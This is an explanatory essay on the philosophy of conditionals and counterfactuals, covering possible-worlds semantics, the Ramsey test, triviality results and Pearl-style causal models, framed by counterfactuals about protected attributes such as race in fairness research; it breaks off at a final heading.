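# Conditionals evaluated in causal models, and the truth of counterfactuals about protected attributes

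## What do indicative and counterfactual conditionals say, and what is a causal model?

A conditional is a sentence with an "if" part, the antecedent, and a "then" part, the consequent. A counterfactual conditional, or counterfactual, is about what would have happened if something had been different. An example is "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." Sentences like this appear in discrimination law, social science and research on whether algorithms treat people fairly. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) gives this example alongside a simpler one: if Suzy had not thrown the rock, the window would not have shattered.

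Most people know roughly how they would check the sentence about the rock, but it is less clear what to imagine for the one about Nora. She might have had other parents, ticked another box on the form, or had a surname that the admissions committee read differently. Philosophers have two main methods for saying what would make such a sentence true. They can compare the actual world with possible worlds that resemble it, or they can write equations for what depends on what, then change the equations and solve them again. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that either method gives coherent results for categories like race, but their argument is hard to judge without knowing how the methods work on easier cases.

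### Two kinds of "if"

English has two sorts of conditional that look almost alike. In 1970 the philosopher Ernest Adams brought out the difference with a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination, and writers on the subject have used versions of it ever since:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

"If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is an indicative conditional, usually written A → C. It is about what is the case if its antecedent is the case. Anybody who knows that Kennedy died of gunshot wounds at another person's hand will accept it. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual, written A □→ C. Accepting it requires something more, such as a belief that a second gunman was waiting in case Oswald failed. As far as we know, Oswald acted alone, and so as far as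 we know the indicative is true and the counterfactual is false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactuals*, 2019).

Indicative and counterfactual conditionals also differ in whether a speaker can use them after denying the antecedent. After "Bob never danced", it is odd to add "if Bob danced, Leland danced", but "if Bob had danced, Leland would have danced" is fine. The name "counterfactual" is a little misleading, because the antecedent need not be false. A doctor may reason that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now, and conclude that Jones probably did take arsenic.

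The indicative version of Nora's sentence is "If Nora is not Latina, she was not denied admission." Someone who has read the rejection letter will dismiss this, because the letter shows that she was denied admission, whatever her ancestry turns out to be. They may still believe the counterfactual. A complaint of discrimination depends on the counterfactual, and the letter does not settle whether it is true.

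### Why a truth table is not enough

The "if" of elementary logic is the material conditional, which is false when the antecedent is true and the consequent is false, and true in every other case. Frege made it part of his new logic in 1879, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals*, it is still the first theory of conditionals that students learn.

The material conditional is close to useless for counterfactuals. Nora is Latina, so the antecedent of her sentence is false, and a material conditional with a false antecedent is true. But the same reasoning makes "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have been denied admission all the same" true, along with "if Nora had not been Latina, the moon would have fallen into the sea". Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, thought indicatives had the same problem. He imagined an opinion survey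 with the statement that if the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons. Being sure that China will stay out does not give a respondent a reason to mark the statement true. Nor do the truth values of a conditional's two parts determine the truth value of the whole. As Stalnaker also pointed out, one can know whether the baseball player Willie Mays played in the American League, and whether he hit four hundred, without knowing whether he would have hit four hundred had he played there.

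Silva (2023) defends the material reading of counterfactuals in *Subjunctive Conditionals Are Material*, rejecting the standard objections to it, including that it counts too many sentences as true. This view departs from the consensus, as Silva acknowledges.

If the truth values of the parts are not enough to settle whether a counterfactual is true, other facts must help, and it is hard to say which. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem in 1947 with an unstruck match. When we say "If I had struck this match, it would have lit", we assume that there was oxygen in the room and that the match was dry. We must not also assume that the match stayed unlit, although that is a fact too. Keeping only the facts that would still have held if the match had been struck doesn't solve the problem, because it explains one counterfactual by means of others. The same problem arises for Nora.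 Her grades, school, home address and surname are all facts, and the verdict may depend on which of them we hold fixed.

### The nearest worlds

Stalnaker's answer uses possible worlds, complete ways that things might have been. Take a world in which the antecedent is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one; the conditional is true if the consequent is true there. To make this exact he introduced a selection function f. Given an antecedent A and a world w, f returns a single world f(A, w), and

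A □→ C is true at w if and only if C is true at f(A, w).

The function must return a world where A is true. If A is true at w, the function returns w itself, since no other world resembles w as closely. Its choices for different antecedents must fit one consistent ordering of worlds by resemblance to w. For an impossible antecedent, it returns an "absurd world" where every sentence is true. Many functions meet these conditions, and Stalnaker held that the context in which people use the sentence determines which one applies.

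David Lewis thought that a single nearest world was too much to hope for. In a paper of 1973, Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, takes the supposition that the composers Bizet and Verdi were compatriots. There is a world where both are French and a world where both are Italian, and neither need be closer to ours. Nor does there have to be a nearest world at all. Suppose that Lewis had been over seven feet tall: for any world where he is seven feet and some fraction of an inch, there is another where the fraction is half as big and which is, to that extent, closer to the facts. His own condition allows for both possibilities:

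The counterfactual A □→ C is true at a world w if and only if A is true at no accessible world, or some accessible world where A and C are both true is closer to w than any world where A is true and C is false.

An accessible world is one that is possible relative to w. If there are nearest A-worlds, the condition holds exactly when C is true at all of them.

The disagreement about ties could matter a lot for Nora. Suppose several worlds where she is not Latina are tied for closest to ours, and the committee admits her in some and turns her down in others. On Lewis's account, "she would have been admitted" and "she would have been turned down" are then both false. Stalnaker's function has to pick one world, so one of the two sentences is true, though the facts don't determine which. Lewis also discusses a compromise, using a technique of Bas van Fraassen's, that counts a sentence as true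 only if it is true on every way of breaking the tie, and as false only if it is false on every way. On this compromise, neither sentence about Nora is true or false.

### Nixon's button

The theory depends on what closeness means. If closeness is just overall resemblance, the theory gives wrong answers, as Kit Fine showed in 1975 with the sentence "If President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." Suppose this sentence is true, as it easily could be, and that no nuclear holocaust ever happens. A world where Nixon presses the button and a wiring fault stops the signal is surely much more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war. So the nearest worlds where he presses the button contain no holocaust, and the theory wrongly makes the counterfactual false.

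Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that the kind of resemblance that matters for counterfactuals need not be the kind we notice first. He proposed to infer the right kind from counterfactuals whose truth value we already know. He assumed that the actual world has deterministic laws, that the button works perfectly, and that Nixon doesn't press it, and he compared four sorts of world in which Nixon does. A "miracle" here is an event that breaks the laws of the actual world.

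| World | What happens | How it compares with the actual world |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain; he presses the button and the missiles fly | Identical until just before the button-press; one tiny miracle |
| w2 | Nixon presses the button without any miracle | Under deterministic laws, different at every moment of the past |
| w3 | As in w1, but a further tiny miracle stops the signal | Roughly similar afterwards, but with a fingerprint on the button and a click on the tape |
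| w4 | As in w1, but an enormous miracle stops the signal and wipes out every trace | Identical again soon afterwards and for ever |

The counterfactual is true only if w1 is the closest. Lewis therefore ranked the respects of similarity in this order:

1. Above all, avoid large and widespread breaches of law.
2. Next, make the region of space and time in which particular facts match perfectly as large as possible.
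3. After that, avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Approximate similarity of particular fact counts for little or nothing, even in matters we care about greatly.

World w4 fails on the first item and w2 on the second. World w3 has the same stretch of perfect match as w1 but needs one more small miracle, and the extra miracle adds only an approximate likeness, which counts for almost nothing. So w1 ranks first, and Fine's sentence is true.

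The answer is ingenious, but its fourth item was doubtful from the start. In a case from Sidney Morgenbesser, someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" sounds right, but only if the coin still lands heads in the worlds where you bet, and that is a particular fact from after those worlds diverge from ours. Lewis knew of the case and admitted that he could not say why such facts matter in some examples but not in others.

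More generally, Lewis fitted the ranking to verdicts that people already share, so the method has little to start from when they disagree about the counterfactual itself, as they well may about Nora. Nixon's decision also happens at a definite time, so we know where to put the small miracle. It is much harder to say at what point in Nora's history, or her family's, a small miracle would make her not Latina.

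### Causal models

A causal model represents a limited system with a set of variables and specifies how the values of some variables depend on the values of others. It doesn't use any measure of how similar two worlds are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the method to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Its modern form comes mainly from the work of Judea Pearl and of Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines.

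In *Subjective Causality* (2024), a causal model M consists of a signature (U, V, R) and a collection F of structural equations. U is the set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. V is the set of endogenous variables, each of which has an equation in F that determines its value from the values of other variables. R gives the values each variable can take. A variable for an event usually takes the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

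In a structural equation, the variables on the right determine the variable on the left. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill, with the equation Flame = Gas level × Igniter. In algebra, we could divide both sides by Igniter to get an equation for the gas level, but that equation would not be structural, because raising the flame some other way, such as by pouring on kerosene, does not change the gas level.

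One can draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second. The graph shows which variables a given variable depends on, but not how it depends on them. If no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, the model is acyclic (some authors say recursive).

Call a choice of values for all the exogenous variables a context. In an acyclic model, each context determines a unique value for every other variable, and much of the later theory relies on this property. It holds because, as *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* notes, one can order the variables so that each depends only on earlier ones, then solve the equations in that order. A model with cycles may have several solutions or none. For example, if the variables take only the values 0 and 1, the equations P = Q and Q = P have two solutions, while P = Q and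 Q = 1 − P have none.

A stock example in this literature, found for instance in the textbook section *Counterfactual Reasoning*, is a firing squad. A captain may signal to two riflemen. Each fires if the captain signals and not otherwise, and the prisoner dies if at least one of them fires. Let C be the captain's signal (no longer the consequent of a conditional), X and Y the shots of the two riflemen, and D the prisoner's death. C is exogenous, and the equations for the rest are:

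- X = C
- Y = C
- D = X or Y

The "or" in the last equation is inclusive, so D is 1 when X, Y, or both are 1. The graph has arrows from C to X and Y, and from X and Y to D. The graph would be the same if it took two bullets to kill the prisoner and the last equation were D = X and Y.

If the captain signals, C = 1. The first equation then gives X = 1 and the second gives Y = 1. From these values, the third gives D = 1, so the prisoner dies. If C = 0, the same steps give X = Y = D = 0.

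The model leaves out whether the rifles are loaded, along with many other conditions. Whoever writes the equations assumes that these conditions stay as the equations require. To that extent, a causal model deals with Goodman's problem by having its maker declare what depends on what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactuals reports a worry that one may not be able to understand the equations without already understanding counterfactuals. X = C does look very much like a claim about what the first rifleman would do with and without the signal. If so, causal models do not reduce counterfactuals to something more basic, although they may still show how to derive complicated counterfactuals from simple ones.

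Four variables with two values each allow sixteen combinations, but only two satisfy all three equations: everybody acts and the prisoner dies, or nobody acts and he lives. In both, the riflemen fire if the captain signals. But "if the first rifleman had not fired, the prisoner would still have died", said after an execution, supposes that the captain signalled and the first rifleman did not fire. One of the equations therefore has to change before we can use the model to determine whether the statement is true.

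## What is the Ramsey test, and which conditionals does it cover?

We can suppose that the first rifleman did not fire by changing an equation in a model or, following an older idea, by changing our beliefs. According to the Ramsey test, we should accept "if A, C" when adding A hypothetically to our beliefs leads us to C. Applying the test requires only beliefs and the ability to suppose something for the sake of argument, not equations or a ranking of worlds. The test works well for many indicatives, but philosophers disagree about whether it also works for counterfactuals, such as the one about Nora.

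### A footnote about a cake

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, described the test in a footnote to a 1929 essay that appeared after his death in *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1931). The footnote accompanies an example about a man who has a cake and decides not to eat it because he thinks it would make him ill. We think he is mistaken, but it is hard to say what his mistake is. If he believes only the material conditional, "either I won't eat the cake or I'll be ill", his belief is true, because he doesn't eat the cake.

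Ramsey answered that, before the man decides, he and we have different degrees of belief that he will be ill given that he eats the cake. When two people argue about whether C is true if A is, and both are unsure about A, they add A "hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then argue about C. This fixes their degrees of belief in C given A, which become void if A turns out to be false. For someone already certain that A is false, the question has no meaning except as one "about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses".

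If a man doesn't eat a cake and doesn't get ill, people can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether he would have got ill if he had eaten it. Ramsey traced this disagreement to general rules, such as "anyone who eats a rotten cake gets ill", which he called variable hypotheticals. He considered these rules habits of judgement rather than propositions, so another person can decline to share one but cannot strictly contradict it. On his account, "If A, C" means that one can infer C from A together with certain facts and laws that the context indicates.

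Ramsey gave a pair of conditionals like the Oswald sentences, about a meeting that passed a motion unanimously. If a certain man was there, he voted for it. But we may know him well enough to say that if he had been there, he would have opposed it. We base the first conditional on the recorded vote and the second on the man's character.

In a note of 1928, almost twenty years before Goodman's match example, Ramsey asked which facts we may add to the antecedent when we evaluate a conditional. Sisti explains in *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual* that Ramsey required these facts to be true and not to conflict, by any law, with the antecedent. In some cases he also restricted their dates. For example, if we say "if it had rained, he would have come all the same", we may not rely on the fact that he came.

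Two opposed conditionals can still both be acceptable under these rules. Suppose there was a meeting, and I say that if there had been no meeting, I would have gone for a walk. That is reasonable if we hold fixed that I like exercise and that the secretary is careful about sending notices. But it is reasonable to say that I would not have gone for a walk if we hold fixed that I received a notice of the meeting. Nora's sentence leaves open at least as much about what to hold fixed.

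Ramsey did not think that a counterfactual states a fact. He imagined that people had always believed strawberries cause stomach ache, and so had never eaten any. He called the claim that they would have had no pain if they had eaten them "a consequence of my rule" rather than a fact. He also thought it absurd to suppose that "if he had shuffled the cards, he would have dealt himself the ace" must be clearly true or clearly false. If neither a counterfactual nor its opposite follows from our system of rules, there is no answer to discover. The choice of system is not arbitrary on his view, however, because he expected long enough investigation to lead everybody to the same one.

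### Adams and degrees of belief

Ernest Adams built a theory of indicatives on the footnote's remark about degrees of belief. On his view, the degree to which we should accept A → C is the conditional probability of C given A:

P(C|A) = P(A and C) / P(A), provided that P(A) > 0.

This conditional probability can be very different from the probability of the material conditional. Sisti illustrates the difference with figures for the cake. Suppose we give a probability of 96 per cent to the man not eating it, 1 per cent to his eating it and being ill, and 3 per cent to his eating it and staying well. The material conditional "he won't eat it or he'll be ill" then has a probability of 97 per cent, but the probability that he is ill given that he eats it is 0.01/0.04, or 25 per cent. Adams's theory therefore explains why we reject what the man says, although we are almost sure that the corresponding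 material conditional is true.

The Ramsey test also gives the right answer for "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did." Given that Kennedy was shot and Oswald didn't do it, someone else almost certainly did.

Morton (2004), in *Against the Ramsey Test*, argues that the test fails even for indicatives. If a coin you have never seen before lands heads many times in a row, you will come to suspect that it is biased and expect heads again. But, according to Morton, before any tosses you do not accept that if it lands heads five times it will land heads a sixth time, or even that if it lands heads twenty times it will do so a twenty-first.

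The case of five heads need not be a problem for Adams. Suppose that one coin in a thousand has two heads and the rest are fair. After five heads in a row, the probability of a sixth is only about 52 per cent. After twenty, the probability of another is over 99.9 per cent, but then "if it lands heads twenty times, it will land heads again" no longer sounds wrong, at least to someone who knows how common the two-headed coins are.

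### From beliefs to worlds

Stalnaker arrived at his selection function by way of the Ramsey test. He read Ramsey's footnote as covering only people who have no opinion about A, and he extended the procedure to everyone else. In his version, a person adds A to their beliefs, makes whatever changes are needed to keep them consistent without giving up A, and then considers whether C is true. To get from when we should believe a conditional to when it is true, he replaced the stock of hypothetical beliefs with a possible world.

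The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* calls this a change of theme, because Ramsey did not think that conditionals have truth values. The change also affects the logic. Because Stalnaker's function always picks a single world, one of "if A, C" and "if A, not C" must be true. But someone who adds A to their beliefs may be unable to infer either C or not C, and so may reasonably accept neither conditional.

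Stalnaker's extension has an odd result when we already believe both A and C. Adding A changes nothing, so we must accept "if A, C" even if A has nothing to do with C. Some later authors avoid this with a strengthened test, in which we first suspend judgement about both A and C.

### Lewis's triviality proof

In 1976 Lewis proved that P(C|A) can't in general be the probability that the proposition A → C is true. This rules out a natural way of combining Stalnaker's view that conditionals have truth values with Adams's view.

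Suppose A → C is a proposition, and P(A → C) = P(C|A) for every probability function P in a certain class, whenever P(A) > 0. Suppose also that the class is closed under conditioning, meaning that if P is in the class and P(X) > 0, then the function we get from P by learning X is in the class too. This assumption is reasonable if the word "if" is to keep its meaning when people learn things. Now take any P in the class that gives positive probability to both "A and C" and "A and not C".

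1. P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) × P(C) + P(A → C | not C) × P(not C). This is the law of total probability, which holds for any proposition.
2. P(A → C | C) = P(C | A and C) = 1. The function we get by learning C is in the class, so the equation holds for it. It gives A → C the same probability that it gives C on the condition A, and C is certain once we have learned it.
3. P(A → C | not C) = P(C | A and not C) = 0. The reasoning is the same, except that we have now learned that C is false.
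4. P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C), by the first three lines.
5. P(C|A) = P(C), because P(A → C) = P(C|A) by assumption.

So A can never make C more or less likely, which is absurd. For example, if A is "a fair die lands on an even number" and C is "it lands on six", then P(C|A) is 1/3 and P(C) is 1/6. The proof shows that a proposition "if it's even, it's six" would have to be certain after we learned that the die landed on six, and certainly false after we learned that it didn't. Such a proposition would be true just when the die lands on six, so its probability would be 1/6 instead of the required 1/3.

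One response is to deny that indicatives are propositions. P(C|A) then measures how acceptable a conditional is, and the first line of the proof does not apply, because there is no probability that the conditional is true. Adams took this view, which is close to Ramsey's. The view has difficulty with conditionals that occur inside other sentences. To evaluate "If the light comes on if you press the switch, the bulb is working", we seem to need a probability for its antecedent, which is itself a conditional.

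Another response is to let the proposition that a conditional expresses vary with the speaker's beliefs, an idea van Fraassen developed in 1976. A → C would then mean something different after we had learned C, and the second and third lines would fail. But if two people with different evidence express different propositions with the same sentence, it is hard to see how they could disagree. The remaining option is to give up the equation and keep conditional propositions, as Lewis did for counterfactuals.

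### Gärdenfors's impossibility result

Peter Gärdenfors developed the test without using probabilities. Let K be a belief set, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. Let K\*A be the belief set that results from revising K to accept A. Gärdenfors's version of the Ramsey test puts conditionals among a person's beliefs:

A → C is in K if and only if C is in K\*A.

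In 1986 he proved that this version of the test clashes with plausible principles about how to revise beliefs. The main one is preservation: if A is consistent with what you believe, you should keep all your old beliefs when you accept A. The others are that K\*A contains A and that it is consistent whenever A is. The test and these principles can all hold only if no belief set leaves three mutually exclusive possibilities open.

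To see the problem, suppose exactly one of three people, Ames, Brook and Cole, read Nora's application, and at first nobody knows which. Someone then learns that it was Ames or Brook. If she supposes that it wasn't Ames, preservation lets her keep what she has learned, so she concludes that it was Brook. By the test, she believes "if it wasn't Ames, it was Brook". A second person learns that it was Ames or Cole and so believes, by the same reasoning, "if it wasn't Ames, it was Cole".

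A third person learns that it was Ames. It follows that it was Ames or Brook, and that it was Ames or Cole, so he believes everything the other two believe. Since conditionals count as beliefs, he must also believe both of their conditionals. When he supposes that it wasn't Ames, he has to conclude that it was Brook and that it was Cole. But only one person read the application, so his new beliefs are inconsistent.

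Giving up preservation would avoid the problem, but the first two people seem to reason well when they rely on it. Isaac Levi's solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to keep conditionals out of K. A person may accept a conditional because of how they are disposed to change their beliefs, without believing a further proposition about the world. The third person then shares the other two's factual beliefs but need not accept their conditionals. This seems right, because someone who is sure that it was Ames may have no idea who else it might have been.

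As Günther and Sisti (2022) note in *Ramsey's conditionals*, it is not clear that the result affects Ramsey either. He spoke of believing conditionals but did not think this gave them truth values.

### Does the test cover counterfactuals?

The Ramsey test is usually thought not to cover counterfactuals, and the Oswald sentences show why. I believe that Kennedy was shot. When I add to my beliefs that Oswald didn't shoot him, I keep this belief and conclude that somebody else did. I therefore accept the indicative by this test, but to evaluate the counterfactual I have to drop my belief that Kennedy was shot. Similarly, when we add the belief that Nora is not Latina, we still believe that she received a rejection letter, but we have to drop that belief to evaluate the counterfactual.

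Adams's version also has difficulty when we are certain that A is false, because P(A) is then zero and P(C|A) is undefined. Adams at one point stipulated that P(C|A) is 1 in such cases, but that makes every counterfactual with a certainly false antecedent acceptable, just as the material conditional makes them all true. He later proposed using probabilities from before we learned that A was false. Others have taken conditional probability as basic, so that it can have a value even when P(A) is zero.

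Günther and Sisti argue that the usual answer misreads Ramsey. The last sentence of the footnote deals with people who are certain that the antecedent is false, and the cake story ends with a disagreement about a counterfactual. Ramsey's account of conditionals as inferences from A, together with facts and laws, applies to both indicatives and counterfactuals. It also explains why the Oswald sentences differ, since only one of the inferences may use the fact that Kennedy was shot.

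They admit that Ramsey's text contains a tension, because his account of inference covers counterfactuals but his account of degrees of belief does not. Their remedy is imaging, a procedure Lewis introduced in 1976. Ordinary conditioning on A discards the worlds where A is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest, whereas imaging on A moves each world's probability to the nearest world where A is true. The result is defined even if we were certain that A was false, so long as A is possible. The probability of Stalnaker's conditional "if A, then C" equals the probability of C after imaging on A, because the conditional is true at a world exactly when C is true at the nearest world where A is true.

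In the cake story, both we and the man are certain that he neither ate the cake nor became ill. If, by his rules, he is ill in the nearest world where he eats the cake, imaging gives him a probability of 1 that he would have been ill. By our rules, he is well in the nearest such world, so we get 0. We can get a value in between if we are unsure which world is actual.

Günther and Sisti are right about what Ramsey wrote. But to extend the test in this way, they need an ordering of worlds, which they suggest we can derive from a person's rules. Whether this gives the right counterfactuals depends on which rules we use. Ramsey himself said that "if A had happened, C would have happened" normally relies on a causal law, meaning a rule in which C describes events no earlier than those in A and the accompanying facts. But a 1981 example by William Harper shows that order in time is not enough.

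### Harper's executive

Schulz (2011) retells the example in *If you'd wiggled A, then B would've changed*. Jones and several other young executives are competing for a promotion. The company can't choose between them, so it has a psychologist test them on Thursday morning for qualities that go with success in business. It makes its decision that afternoon but won't announce it until Monday. On Friday morning Jones learns that the promotion went to whoever scored highest for ruthlessness, but he doesn't know who that was.

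That afternoon Jones has to decide whether to fire Smith, who has missed his minimum output for the third period running. Company policy is to fire Smith at once. Jones thinks that what he does will be evidence of how ruthless he is, and so of how he scored. Should he accept "If I fire Smith, I will get promotion"?

The probability that Jones will get the promotion given that he fires Smith is high, so by the test he should accept the conditional. Schulz thinks this is wrong because the company has already made its decision and firing Smith can't affect it. Ramsey's condition about time wouldn't exclude the inference either, since Monday's announcement comes after the firing. Schulz concludes that the usual reading of a conditional requires A to bring about C, and that being able to conclude C on learning A is not enough.

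Schulz's sentence is an indicative and seems to have a good evidential reading. A colleague who knows the whole story might say, "If Jones fired Smith, he's got the promotion." Schulz allows that some speakers have such a reading, but thinks it is marginal for counterfactuals. The test would be clearer if Jones got the promotion and said on Monday, "If I hadn't fired Smith, I wouldn't have got it." That is plainly false, even though firing Smith was good evidence that he would get the promotion. So the example is better evidence about counterfactuals, which Schulz mainly wants to explain, than about indicatives.

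On Schulz's account, a counterfactual is true if A, together with certain facts about the actual world, causally entails C. To define causal entailment, Schulz adapts Pearl's causal models, allowing a variable a third value besides 1 and 0: u, for "undecided". A variable's direct causes are the variables on the right side of its equation. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give the variables in the premises their stated values, and set all the others to u.
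2. Wherever the direct causes of an undecided variable now determine its value, fill that value in.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes. The premises causally entail C if C is now true.

The procedure never changes a value that is already set, and it never works back from an effect to a cause. If we start with Jones firing Smith, it remains undecided whether Jones is ruthless and whether he is promoted. Ordinarily, we would infer from the firing that Jones is ruthless, and from his ruthlessness that he is promoted.

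Schulz also uses a case from Vladimir Lifschitz, in which a lamp is on exactly when two switches are in the same position. Switch 1 is down, switch 2 is up, and the lamp is off. Intuitively, if switch 1 had been up, the lamp would have been on. To get this result, we set switch 1 to up, keep the fact that switch 2 is up, and leave the lamp undecided. It then follows that the lamp is on. If we also kept the fact that the lamp is off, it would stay off. If we kept that fact instead of the position of switch 2 and used ordinary logic, we could infer that switch 2 would have been down. A causal notion of consequence rules out this last inference, but we still have to decide which facts to keep.

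## How does a causal model make a counterfactual true or false?

Schulz's procedure works out what follows from an antecedent and some facts, but we still have to choose the facts. The standard rule for causal models is to keep the values of the exogenous variables and every equation except those for the variables in the antecedent, and then solve the equations again. In the lamp example, we keep the position of switch 2 but not the state of the lamp. The rule comes from work by David Galles and Judea Pearl in 1998 and by Joseph Halpern in 2000.

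### Replacing an equation

An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves all other equations as they were. (An exogenous variable has no equation, so we just change its value.) The result is a new causal model, a submodel of the original. Let M be a causal model, u a context, and M_A the submodel we get by intervening to make A true. Then:

A □→ C is true in M and u if and only if C is true in the solution of M_A in u.

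Here the antecedent A sets one or more variables to particular values, as in "X = 0 and Y = 1". Antecedents with "or" or "not" need further rules.

Take the firing squad again, with C as the captain's signal, and suppose that he has signalled. To evaluate "if the first rifleman had not fired, the prisoner would still have died", we replace X = C with X = 0:

- C = 1
- X = 0
- Y = C
- D = X or Y

The third line gives Y = 1, and the fourth then gives D = 1. The prisoner still dies, so the counterfactual is true. If we also set Y to 0, then D = 0, so he would have lived if neither rifleman had fired.

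The captain's signal stays at 1, so "If the first rifleman had not fired, the captain would not have signalled" comes out false, although someone who knows how obedient the rifleman is could sensibly infer it. Philosophers call reasoning from a supposed change in an effect to a change in its causes "backtracking", and the rule excludes it. Andreas and Günther, in *The Logic of Causal Models*, exclude it with a rule of proof instead. We may use an equation to infer the value of the variable on its left only if our premises don't mention that variable. If our premises are that the captain signalled and the first rifleman didn't fire, we can use the equations for Y and D, but not the one for X.

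So far, an intervention has been an operation on equations. In the world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a process that overrides a variable's usual causes without interfering with the processes that govern the other variables. A randomised drug trial aims to do this by using a coin flip to decide who gets the drug, so that patients' education and health insurance no longer affect whether they get it. One can also think of an intervention as one of Lewis's small miracles.

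A variable can be changed without intervening on it. In *A Theory of Structural Determination*, Gallow gives the example of bribing the captain to give the order. The bribe makes the first rifleman fire, but only through the equation X = C, which it leaves unchanged.

The rule also assumes modularity: each variable can be changed without altering the equations for the others. Suppose the second rifleman would lose his nerve if he saw his colleague hold fire. Then Y = C would no longer hold after the change to X, so we should not use it in the submodel.

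### When we don't know the context

We often don't know the values of the exogenous variables, and then we can at best work out how probable a counterfactual is. Pearl's procedure for this has three steps:

1. Use the evidence about what happened to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables.
2. Intervene to make the antecedent true.
3. Solve the equations of the submodel, using the updated probabilities.

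Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, give a typical question for this procedure. A student skipped a revision class and failed the exam. How probable is it that the student would have passed if forced to attend? Call the student Tom, and suppose that students are of four types, in these invented proportions:

| Type | With the class | Without the class | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
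| Helped | Passes | Fails | 30% |
| Harmed | Fails | Passes | 10% |
| Hopeless | Fails | Fails | 20% |
| Safe | Passes | Passes | 40% |

A student's type is an exogenous variable, and we assume it does not affect who attends. The exam result depends on type and attendance.

Tom skipped the class and failed, so he is either helped or hopeless. These types make up 30 and 20 per cent of students, so the first step gives a probability of 60 per cent that he is helped and 40 per cent that he is hopeless. In the second step, we set his attendance to "yes", regardless of why he skipped. In the third, he passes if he is helped and fails if he is hopeless, so the probability that he would have passed is 60 per cent. This is lower than the 70 per cent of all students who pass if they attend, because we know from his failure that he is not one of the safe ones.

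It matters that Tom is forced to attend, because in a real school keen students are probably more likely to attend. Hearing that Tom had attended would therefore be evidence that he is keen, but forcing him to attend would not. Park and colleagues argue that people often reason about the first sort of case, and that a theory of counterfactuals shouldn't have to include interventions. They also point out that Pearl's procedure assumes that nothing in the model affects the exogenous variables. A model of supply and demand, for example, is likely to leave out factors that affect supply and demand and are also affected by them.

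### What makes a model correct?

In one model, the prisoner would still have died. Now suppose the second rifleman can't see the captain and fires whenever his colleague does. The equations are then X = C, Y = X, and D = X or Y. As before, either everybody acts and the prisoner dies, or nobody acts and he lives. But if we intervene to set X to 0, we get Y = 0 and D = 0, and the prisoner lives. The counterfactual is true in one model and false in the other, and we couldn't determine which model to use from any record of past executions.

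The rule determines whether a counterfactual is true in a given model. To determine whether it is true without qualification, we also need to know what makes a model correct. On a popular view, which Christopher Hitchcock put forward in 2001, a model is correct when the counterfactuals it encodes are true. If we then use nearest worlds to say when those counterfactuals are true, causal models are only a convenient notation for the theory of Stalnaker and Lewis.

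Gallow objects that the truth of these counterfactuals does not guarantee modularity. Suppose the second rifleman has the day off, so that the equations are X = C and D = X, and suppose the captain doesn't signal. Even if the prisoner would have died had the captain signalled, the prisoner's death might not still depend on the rifleman's shot in the nearest worlds where the captain signals. We could add a counterfactual that requires this dependence, but the same question comes up after a second intervention, and a third, and no finite list of counterfactuals covers them all.

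Gallow proposes instead that an equation is correct if it gives the right value throughout a suitable set of possible worlds, which he calls a causal field. The field must contain the actual world. It must also be closed: for any world in the field and any values of the model's other variables, the nearest worlds where the variables have those values are in the field too. The field therefore covers any number of successive interventions.

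A correct model must also include every dependence among its variables. Suppose that a window breaks if Suzy or Billy throws a rock, and that Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't. A model with an equation for the window but none for Billy's throw is incorrect, even if the window equation is right.

An intervention on a variable is then a supposition that takes us outside that variable's causal field but keeps us inside the fields of all the others. If we bribe the captain, we stay inside the first rifleman's field, so we have not intervened on his shot. Gallow also imagines a captain who doesn't want to kill the prisoner but would gladly let his men blow off steam. If we put a bulletproof screen in front of the prisoner, the captain gives the order and the riflemen fire. We have intervened on the prisoner's death, because the equation connecting it to the shots no longer holds.

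Given this account of correctness, Gallow can say that A □→ C is true without qualification if there is a correct model in which, given the actual context, intervening to make A true makes C true. This explains Morgenbesser's bet, which Lewis could not. Suppose that how the coin lands is pure chance. If the nearest worlds where you bet are the ones we get by making a small change and letting the laws of nature run on, the coin lands tails in some of them, so it is not true that you would have won. Gallow's causal field can contain both the worlds with heads and the worlds with tails. The equation for your winnings is right in all of them, since you win if the coin lands heads and lose if it lands tails. How the coin lands is an exogenous variable, so we keep it at its actual value, heads, when we intervene to make you bet, and it is true that you would have won.

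The account still relies on nearness, because Gallow uses the nearest worlds to say what belongs in a causal field. Anyone unsure which worlds are the nearest ones where Nora is not Latina will be just as unsure which model of her case is correct.

In one of Gallow's examples, a switch sends steam to one of two vents, and a lid on the right-hand vent is hot exactly when the switch is to the left. The lid could be cool because someone has swung it over to the left-hand vent. Its temperature would then still depend on the switch, but it would be hot exactly when the switch is to the right. An ordinary intervention, which replaces the lid's equation with a fixed value, would therefore be wrong in this case. Gallow accepts that whether "if the lid had not been hot" calls for an ordinary intervention depends on whether someone swings the lid across in the nearest worlds where it is cool.

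### Which actions count as interventions?

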